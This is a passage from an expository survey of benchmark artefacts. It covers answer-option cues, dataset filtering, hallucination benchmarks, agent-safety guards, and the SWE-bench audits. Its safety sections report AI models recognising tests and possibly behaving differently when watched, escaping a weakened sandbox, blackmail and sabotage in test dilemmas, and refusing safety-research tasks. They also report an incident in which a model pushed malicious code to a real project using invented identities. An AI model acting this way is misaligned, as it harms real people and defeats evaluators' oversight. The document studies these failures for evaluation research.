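Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation often belongs in a true answer in TruthfulQA, because the questions are about misconceptions. For example, "none" is the correct answer to a question about what bad luck follows from breaking a mirror, and a model may choose it for the right reason. Deleting such pairs removes part of what the test was meant to measure. Audit-Prune kept only 6 of the 22 pairs on superstitions and 3 of the 16 on nutrition, but all 11 about the model's location.

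The cue is still a problem for the total score. True answers open with a negation 25% of the time, and false answers 6% of the time. If the two are independent, only the true answer opens with a negation in 23.5% of pairs, and only the false answer does in 4.5%. A model that picks the answer with the negation when only one has it, and guesses on the remaining 72% of pairs, scores 0.235 + 0.36, or about 60%, without knowing anything about superstitions or nutrition.

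Another solution is to add questions that people wrongly answer with a denial. For example, many people believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, but the true answer to "Can lightning strike the same place twice?" is yes. With enough such questions, always choosing the denial would no longer help, and the superstitions could stay in the test. But somebody has to write and verify the new answers, whereas Audit-Prune only keeps pairs that already exist.

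### Filtering without naming the cue

AFLite, an older filtering algorithm, does not require a list of cues. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of common-sense problems, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) extended it to other language tasks and to images. The algorithm uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each item in a neural network. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and records how often they correctly label items left out of their training. It then deletes the most predictable items and repeats the process until too few items exceed a set level of predictability or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

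On SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, AFLite kept about 182,000 of 550,000 training items. Model accuracy fell from 92% to 62% on the filtered test set, while human accuracy remained high. Training on the items AFLite kept helped with some harder examples. In one group of these, the second sentence repeats a run of words from the first but does not follow from it. A model trained on the third of SNLI that AFLite kept got 46.3% of this group right, compared with 28.2% for one trained on all of SNLI and 19.6% for one trained on a random third.

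AFLite's weakness is that it deletes predictable items regardless of why they are predictable. An item may be easy because of a cue, or because it tests something simple that the embeddings represent well. The result also depends on the network that supplied the embeddings, so filtering may make the test harder for some models than for others. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to evaluation sets and stated the objection in their paper's title, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

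When Namjoo and colleagues used AFLite to select 476 TruthfulQA pairs, the six features still separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 for Audit-Prune. This comparison favours Audit-Prune because it directly reduces that AUC. AFLite may have removed more of the cues that the six features miss, but this test would not show that.

### Repairs that add a cue

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark. Its developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong answers, raising the number of options from four to ten and lowering the accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 10%. But Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, trained on the options alone, scored 41% on MMLU-Pro and 39% on MMLU. Assuming the model guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the answer, it identified 34% of the answers in MMLU-Pro and 19% in MMLU. In one chemistry question,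 the correct answer is "0" and the other nine options all end in the unit "J/K".

Editing existing text can also leave a trace. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied tests in which a model judges whether a set of passages contains everything needed to answer a question. Suppose the question asks where a film's director was born. One passage names the director as Anna Berg, and another gives Anna Berg's birthplace. To make an insufficient set, a benchmark builder has to break the link between them.

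Deleting a passage breaks the link but also makes the set less similar to the question. A simple classifier that used word overlap and length distinguished complete sets from broken ones with an AUC of 0.922 when one passage was missing, and 0.959 when all the supporting passages were. Han and colleagues instead replaced the linking name in the later passage, so that it gave the birthplace of Carla Diaz, for example. The same classifier's AUC fell to 0.568, so the repair appeared to have worked.

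However, a new name often looks out of place in its passage. On 2,214 pairs of passage sets from another dataset, HotpotQA, Han and colleagues scored each passage separately by the probability a language model assigned to its text. This method never compares two passages, so it can't check whether they connect, yet it reached an AUC of 0.997. The edit was clearly detectable, although the two figures come from different datasets and aren't exactly comparable.

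To measure the effect of the edit alone, a control set uses the new name in both passages, which keeps the link intact. A system that responded only to the link would rank the original above this intact edited set half the time, and would always rank the intact edited set above a broken one. A simple classifier trained on the internal states of the model Qwen3.8-27B separated original from broken HotpotQA sets with an AUC of 0.995. But it ranked the original above the intact edited set in 93% of cases, and the intact edited set above the broken one in only 69%.

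This control was also flawed, because the intact version had two edited passages and the broken version had one. When both had two, the 69% rose to about 91%, so the classifier was responding to the link as well as to the edit. How strongly it responded to each varied across three datasets. The result doesn't establish reasoning, since a program could do the same by checking whether two names match.

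Han and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a test by editing text also release an edited version in which the right answer stays the same, and use a program to check the edits. Their checks rejected 125 of 463 candidate pairs because the edit had changed how many words the passage shared with the question, which would have added another cue.

### Replacing the options with free answers

Removing the answer options from a test also removes any cues in them. In answer matching, a method Chandak and colleagues propose, a model receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model compares this answer with a stored correct one. This is easier than judging the answer unaided, because the second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

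They measured how well several grading methods agreed with a trusted verdict, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For difficult questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, the verdict came from a rule-based program. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mainly because models picked the correct option for problems they could not solve on their own. The large model DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers without the stored solution and 0.98 with it. A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.97 with the solution.

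For questions with answers in words, people graded the responses, and recent models' grades again agreed with theirs about as well as two people's grades agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy was more than 20 points lower when models wrote their own answers than when they chose from options, and some models changed places in the rankings. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

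The main drawback is the loss of questions. Many make sense only with their options, such as "Which of the following is correct?", and others have several right answers. Excluding both kinds removed more than half of the questions and shifted the mix towards science and mathematics, leaving far fewer on law, history and psychology. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

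TruthfulQA is a difficult case for this method because there are many truthful ways to correct a misconception. A grader would need to accept several correct answers, as the original version of the test did. Free answers also make the score depend more on the grader, which can have faults, and a model can still repeat answers it memorised in training.

### How copies inherit an artefact

One inherited artefact is a difference in answer length that comes from HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false or unsupported statements by a language model). ChatGPT generated the false answers and selected the more difficult ones (*HaluEval*, 2023). In the question-answering part, the selected false answers average 11.2 words, while the correct answers average 2.3.

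Namjoo and colleagues' six features separated the two kinds of answer with an AUC of 0.973, but only 0.544 without the length-related features. The flaw was already public, since Turner and Kurzeja had advised against using HaluEval in January 2025 and *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same difference in length.

HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples, with their labels, word for word from HaluEval. On those examples, the six features reached an AUC of 0.971 without access to the question or the supporting text. Switching from HaluEval to HaluBench to avoid the length cue would still leave it in two thirds of the items.

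*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examines how much of the reported progress in hallucination detection came from artefacts. A comparison of answer texts alone reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, so the paper treats that benchmark as compromised. Its two controls are HaluBench, whose answers it describes as freely generated, and RAGTruth. On HaluBench, two detectors trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, which the paper takes as evidence of real detection ability. On RAGTruth, none of the 22 methods did significantly better than chance.

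Given the copied items, another possible explanation is that the two detectors learned to recognise long answers. This is unproven, because the study used only 500 HaluBench items and it is unclear how many of them came from HaluEval. The text comparison was at chance on HaluBench, but it measured shared wording rather than length. Testing the detectors on answers of equal length would help settle the question.

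Reusing a test set's questions is safer than reusing its answers. *CHORD* (2026) tests hallucination detectors with HaluEval's questions and supporting passages, but has language models write new answers and keeps the old false ones only for grading. The original nine-word gap in answer length therefore does not carry over directly. Length may still matter, since Janiak and colleagues found that false answers tend to be longer even when models write them freely.

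A smaller version of a benchmark that closely reproduces the original scores is likely to reproduce the artefacts too. Another research group selected 100 TruthfulQA questions to estimate a model's full score with less computation. Namjoo and colleagues audited 95 of them and found an AUC of 0.702, almost the same as for the whole set.

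## Artefacts in safety tests

A safety test measures how often a model does something harmful, or how well a guard prevents this. A guard is a program, often a language model, that approves or blocks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. An artefact in a safety test can make a guard look safer than it is, and a company may then trust that guard to stop an agent from deleting files or making payments. A company may also reject a guard that works because an artefact made it look worse than it is.

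Suppose every attack in a benchmark is inside a certain tag, and a guard has learned to block any action that follows the tag. The guard stops every attack in the benchmark, but in real use it misses attacks that come without the tag and blocks harmless actions that follow it.

### Simple rules that predict the labels

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) audited three public collections of agent records. It first measured how well rules that were too simple to judge an action's safety predicted the labels.

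LinuxArena contains recordings of agents working on software systems, some honestly and others carrying out an attack. The audit used 576 distinct recordings, of which 176 were attacks. Ranking them by average command length, shortest first, separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.910. Differences in who produced the recordings may explain part of this. In one subset of 270 recordings, people wrote all the attacks and a Claude model produced all the honest work. In that subset, the number of actions predicted the label even better than command length did.

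AgentDojo-Traj contains 1,220 single steps from four domains. The rule was a lookup table that recorded whether each tool's steps were mostly safe or mostly unsafe. Its F1 was 0.901 when the training and test steps came from the same mix of domains, and 0.495 when the test steps came from a domain left out of training. Only 17.3% of the steps used a tool that also appeared in another domain. For the rest, the table had no entry for the tool, so it gave the most common label.

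The way a benchmark counts results can also distort scores. AgentHarm-Traj contains 731 steps from 197 interactions. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps and the 125 harmless ones average 1.65, so 72% of the steps are unsafe although 37% of the interactions are harmful. If every step counts equally, a guard that blocks everything has an F1 of 0.836. TS-Guard, a model built to check agents' actions, scored 0.902 when steps counted equally but 0.719 when interactions did.

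TS-Guard was no worse at telling safe from unsafe by the new count. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on unsafe and on safe cases, rose from 0.754 to 0.776. The two step-level scores together imply that it flagged about 97% of unsafe steps and 46% of safe ones. If those rates stay fixed and the unsafe share falls from 72% to 37%, then

F1 = (2 × 0.37 × 0.97) / (0.37 × 0.97 + 0.63 × 0.46 + 0.37) ≈ 0.70.

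The change in the mix therefore accounts for the whole drop. An agent in ordinary use probably meets far fewer harmful requests than this, so false alarms would be a bigger problem there than a score of 0.902 suggests.

### Whether a guard uses the cue

As with partial-input tests, a simple rule's success does not prove that a guard relies on the same cue. In the LinuxArena records, suspicion scores from a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 separated attacks from honest work with an average AUC of 0.896 among recordings with commands of similar length, so the monitor was not relying on length alone. AgentHarm-Traj has 16 groups of steps in which the same tool call, with the same arguments, is safe in one context and unsafe in another. TS-Guard gave the unsafe versions an average risk score of 0.922 and the safe versions 0.413, so it was not relying on the tool's name alone.

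Evidence that a guard's decisions vary with a cue is more suggestive. In AgentDojo-Traj, the attack templates put text from outside sources inside an "INFORMATION" tag. All 352 unsafe steps have this tag in their history, and so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, blocked 74% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. But steps with the tag also differ from the others in what the user asked for and what happened earlier, and Haiku could have been responding to those differences.

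Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore ran a paired test. They made edited copies of 64 steps that contained the tag, half of them safe. In one copy, they renamed the tag "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT"; in another, they replaced the tools' names with meaningless codes; and in a control, they changed only the layout of the data. Haiku and a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged each version three times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

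The table gives the change in the share of steps blocked, in percentage points.

| Edit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Tag renamed | −8.33 | 0.00 |
| Tool names replaced with codes | +11.46 | +1.04 |
| Layout only | −1.56 | +1.04 |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits affected only its false alarms. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 82% with the renamed tag and fell to 62% with the coded tool names. A developer could therefore judge the same guard quite differently depending on the tag's name.

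Luna barely reacted to the tag change, although it too had blocked safe steps about 10 percentage points more often when they contained the tag. A compressed copy of TS-Guard changed its decision on three of the 64 steps when the tag changed. All three guards were tested on a benchmark that contains the cue, but only Haiku responded strongly to it.

Some of Haiku's response may have been reasonable, because the new tag explicitly labels the content as untrusted, and an unfamiliar code in place of a tool's name could justify more caution. No independent reviewers checked whether the edits preserved the meaning, and the 64 steps were not a representative sample.

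### Test recognition

A safety test of a model, as opposed to a guard, usually puts the model in a situation where it could do harm and records what it does. In test recognition, which developers call evaluation awareness, the model infers from features of the situation that it is being tested. One such feature might be an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. If the feature makes the model behave better, it is an artefact, because it raises the score without improving the model's conduct elsewhere.

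Developers know about this artefact and have not managed to remove it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered the findings in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It reported that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

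In Anthropic's own testing, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, more often said they suspected a test than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

The company also looks for cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence links recognition to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to results quoted in a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic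 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The 43% is consistent with AISI's 96%, which comes from a different test and counts any run in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested.

### Suspicion and behaviour

When a model's reasoning mentions that it might be in a test, this does not show whether the model would have acted differently without that suspicion. The post by cheema makes this complaint about the 43% figure, arguing that Anthropic says little about whether recognising the test made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much.

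A low rate of misbehaviour in tests is harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs and suspects a test in 40% of them. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate is 3% with or without it. If the model never misbehaves when suspicious, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 60% of runs, where the rate is 0.03 / 0.60 = 5%. If it is suspicious in 96% of runs, the rate in the remaining 4% is 0.03 / 0.04 = 75%. This is an extreme case, and it assumes that the two groups of runs are otherwise alike, but the same 3% is compatible with very different behaviour outside the test.

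Comparing suspicious and unsuspicious runs in real transcripts would not show whether suspicion changes behaviour. An extreme scenario may both provoke suspicion and make misbehaviour more or less likely, so the two groups could differ even if suspicion had no effect.

A model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and that this recognition was "not always verbalized". Counts of comments about being tested are also open to artefacts, because they can rise for reasons unrelated to test recognition. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic assessment, records that Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and new ways of phrasing them than to a large change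 in how the model reasoned about tests.

A model can also believe it is in a test when its actions have real consequences. In an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports AISI's finding that the model, in its reasoning, frequently justified such actions by treating real targets as simulated. The model continued its attacks even after repeatedly receiving information that the targets were real. Believing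 it is in a simulation may therefore make a model behave worse as well as better.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests after the incident. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

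Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine the model. Most could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This large fall is encouraging, but Mythos 5.2 also suspects a test most often of the three, which raises the same question as the earlier result.

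### More realistic tests

Evaluators try to make tests look more like ordinary work so that models are less likely to recognise them. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company acknowledges that its measures of test recognition are imperfect, and it intends to maintain other arguments for safety alongside these tests.

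OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks taken from real work should give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test. However, Astra would also have drawn fewer flags if it had recognised the simulation more often than Sol did.

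In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models in a realistic setting, as coding assistants inside an AI company with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety-relevant research, which limits what the test can establish about them, since a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it. They also found that the Opus version was less likely than Sonnet to recognise, unprompted, that it was being tested. Both models faced the same test, so this difference doesn't show how much the realism helped.

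To measure that, an evaluator could run one model on two versions of a scenario, with and without the features that reveal it is a test, and compare both what the model does and what it says. OpenAI did something similar for monitoring when it told GPT-6 Astra that somebody was reading its reasoning. In some cases the model then wrote much less reasoning. This is direct evidence that observation changed how much the model wrote, but not that it changed how safely the model acted.

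Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need to examine models' internals, because models may adapt their behaviour when they recognise a test.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers can create an artefact themselves by training a model on situations that resemble a safety test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using tests based on fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that a company plans to shut it down, and the model has the means to blackmail an engineer. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Anthropic had finished the model's initial training before it published the blackmail scenario, so contamination from that publication cannot explain the results.

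The team generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new responses using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%.

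Training on cases like the test almost eliminated the problem as the test measured it, but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall. A developer could not tell from the 1% result alone that the wider problem remained.

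Training worked better with examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the model has no tools to misuse or shutdown to avoid. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the model as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model trained on the advice also did better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for it.

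In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, a detail that should not matter. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then relies on what it learned about AI characters from fiction. To change how models expect AIs to behave, they trained them on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of AIs that behave well, none of them written to resemble the test. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

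Anthropic trained only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training examples it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. However, the blackmail test alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

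## Why flawed benchmarks stay in use

Researchers often keep using a benchmark after others have published its faults. They want to compare new models with old ones, corrections do not reach every user, and nobody has clear authority to withdraw a benchmark. SWE-bench is the best-documented example. OpenAI has promoted two replacements for it and later found serious faults in both.

### How reviewers built SWE-bench Verified

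OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the original benchmark underestimated models because some tasks were almost impossible. In one, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. To pass the hidden test, the model's fix had to produce a warning in the exact words that the library's developers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the model could not see.

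Ninety-three Python developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI took its 500 from the rest.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose on tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers removed many impossible tasks. Epoch AI later put the share of flawed tasks in Verified at 5% to 10%, mainly because three people had checked each task.

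### The audits of Verified and Pro

By February 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

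The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks. They were tasks that a strong model often failed, which makes them more likely to be faulty, because a test that rejects correct answers makes models fail. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but it is already well above Epoch AI's estimate. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% may have been close to the highest score a model could earn through skill alone.

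OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of these faults and contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Pro has 731 public tasks, which often require changes to several files. The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited Pro and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined the code and ran tests for each one, and a researcher made the final decision, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their count was 249. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

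The 59.4% for Verified and 30% for Pro don't show that Pro is the sounder benchmark, because the first figure is a share of 138 hard tasks and the second is a share of the whole set. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, applied the same method to both benchmarks. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both predicted that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct solution. Among tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be overly strict or sound, the pair flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. The overly strict tasks came from Pro and from the part of the original SWE-bench left out of Verified, and the sound tasks all came from Verified.

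| | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks OpenAI reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks OpenAI found faulty | About 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Faulty tasks as a share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Tasks Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict | 117 (23%) | 258 (35%) |

By this measure, Pro has more overly strict tests than Verified, the benchmark it was meant to replace. The comparison is not conclusive, because Aggarwal and Hu could measure the rate of false flags only on Verified. They had no Pro tasks that were known to be sound.

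### Why repository tasks share the same faults

An overly strict test rejects correct work. One Verified task concerns a date-selection tool in Django that crashed when a user entered an enormous year. According to the issue, the tool only has to stop crashing, but the test passes only if it returns exactly "0-0-0". Returning the date as entered, which the tool already does for other invalid dates, would be a reasonable fix but would fail the test.

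Low-coverage tests, by contrast, accept incomplete work. Dan and colleagues describe a Pro task that requires a cache, a store of recent results that a program can reuse. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a model could pass with a cache that never saves or finds anything.

Both faults arise because each task reuses an issue, a code change and tests from a real software project. The project's developers wrote all three for one another and could settle unclear points in discussion. They wrote the tests to check their chosen solution, not every possible one. A single change may also resolve several issues. One Verified task describes one bug in a function from the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model can fix the described bug and still fail.

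Pro's designers added written requirements to each issue but still took the tests from the original change. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, says that Pro follows "the same mining recipe" as Verified. The fault also appears in SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 of its tasks and concluded that the tests in 1,091 (48%) reject a correct solution. The auditors ran the tests to confirm each suspected fault, but the two groups of AI models they used still disagreed about 128 of the 1,091.

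Flawed benchmarks can be repaired, but it takes a lot of work. For the revised version of Pro, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. They generally rewrote unclear instructions instead of loosening the tests, and a second engineer then had to solve the rewritten task from its text alone. The combined total of 480 repaired and discarded tasks is much higher than OpenAI's count, partly because 228 of the repairs were to the grading software or the test environment.

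The best system solves 99.4% of the revised set. Models had improved since the earlier tests, but some of the earlier failures clearly came from faults in the tasks. In one task about listing Mac applications, the hidden test required the name "Sample" without the ".app" ending, but the instructions did not include this requirement. No system had solved it before the repair, and all five did afterwards. Faults like this can keep a benchmark in use for longer, because they lower scores and make it look as if models still have plenty of room to improve.

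### Continued use after the audits

*TestJack* said in October 2026, eight months after OpenAI's first audit, that Verified "remains the de facto standard" for testing coding agents. The SWE-bench website, which has news from May 2026, lists Verified among its leaderboards and recommends it for "reliable evaluation". In October, three months after OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro, Dan and colleagues wrote that developers widely report Pro scores when they release models. Dan and colleagues made the revised version, so they have an interest in Pro's popularity. These sources describe the field in general and do not show which developers kept announcing Verified scores after February.

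Users have had plenty of warning about benchmarks in general. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about benchmarks' limitations.

### Comparison, cost and incentives

The simplest reason to keep using an old test is probably that it lets people compare models. In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that switching is hard "because people want to see comparisons of a new model with previous models". A Google spokesperson told The Markup that the company reports academic benchmarks so that researchers can put its progress in context, and acknowledged that these tests can have problems such as leaked data.

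Changing a benchmark breaks this continuity. The research firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an index of coding agents. According to The Decoder, the firm replaced Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions. The score of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76, although the model had not changed. A reader comparing scores from May and June could wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

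The cost of rerunning models is a weaker explanation, and it depends on the repair. If maintainers rewrite the instructions, models have to attempt the tasks again. In tests by Dan and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 used between 1.3 and 2.6 million tokens per task solved, depending on the software around it. A full run on the 642 revised tasks therefore took roughly 0.8 to 1.6 billion tokens. Nobody can rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn.

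If maintainers change only the tests, they can regrade solutions that models have already submitted. Aggarwal and Hu did this for the 30 best submissions to Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 108 flagged tasks, drafted looser tests for 93 and declined to change the other 15. This took fewer than 800,000 tokens, and the researchers then ran the failed solutions against the new tests without rerunning any agent. People still have to check that the new tests are fair, but the computing required is small compared with that work.

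*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) argues that commercial incentives also help keep flawed benchmarks in use. A company has little reason to abandon a test that makes its model look good, and benchmark developers may want to protect their earlier work and reputation. Companies advertise high scores. The Markup reports that Google's chief executive announced a score of 90.0% on the exam benchmark MMLU, and that Mark Zuckerberg promoted a score of about 82 for Meta's model. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

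This is evidence that companies value high scores, but not that they keep flawed tests to get them. Overly strict tests lower scores, so a company would gain from correcting them. A company's incentive also depends on how well its own model does. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests, so OpenAI had a competitive reason to want Pro dropped. However, Dan and colleagues, some of whom work for Scale AI, the company behind Pro, also found faults in a large share of the tasks, which supports OpenAI's audit.

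### Corrections that do not reach users

A researcher may use a flawed benchmark because the description they read leaves out the correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a guide from June 2026, describes Verified as 500 problems that people had checked and found "solvable and unambiguous". The passage repeats the 2024 account and does not mention the audit published four months before the guide. One guide cannot show how common such omissions are, but research on withdrawn datasets provides broader evidence.

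Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied the use of two image datasets after their creators withdrew them in 2019. DukeMTMC contained video of people on a university campus, and MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of faces. Critics had objected to how the creators collected the images and how others used them. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives, the researchers found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M in papers published in 2020. If the rest of the papers were similar, the totals would be about 365 and 270. In a post on the same research, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they note that many of the papers using DukeMTMC appeared at leading conferences.

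Most of this use was through derivatives, such as cropped or cleaned versions of the images, which remained available from other websites. The creators also hadn't clearly told people to stop using the data. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M and told a journalist that "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research rules, but not through the dataset's official channels, and the dataset's web page simply stopped working.

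Even a clear notice would have been hard to attach to the data. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues checked for a permanent identifier had one, and only six of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or similar information for finding the data. In 42 of 446 cases, the researchers could not work out which dataset a paper had used. Similarly, two groups have published separate repairs of SWE-bench Pro, called SWE-Bench Pro V2 and SWE-Bench Pro Verified, so a score reported on "SWE-bench Pro" may refer to any of three sets of tasks.

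The creators withdrew these collections on ethical grounds, and some users may have disagreed with the objections but still considered the data accurate. People could react differently if they learned that a test gives wrong scores. But authors also keep citing retracted scientific papers, many of which contain errors or invented results. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) counts more than 60,000 retractions and mentions a study in which some authors resisted having their citations of such papers flagged. Some of these citations may reflect the continued influence effect, in which people rely on information they know to be wrong, but a researcher who never sees the correction can make the same mistake.

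### Proposals for withdrawing a benchmark

A journal can retract a paper, but no organisation has a similar role for benchmarks. OpenAI could stop using Pro and advise others to do the same, but could not withdraw it, because it belonged to Scale AI. San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure that a benchmark's developers or an outside body, such as a government agency or an industry group, could follow. The outside body could act even if the developers refused or had abandoned the benchmark.

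In the first stage, assessment, reviewers check the benchmark against seven criteria:

- models score close to the maximum
- models have seen the answers
- the mix of items or labels is unbalanced
- too many answers or labels are wrong
- the task no longer matters
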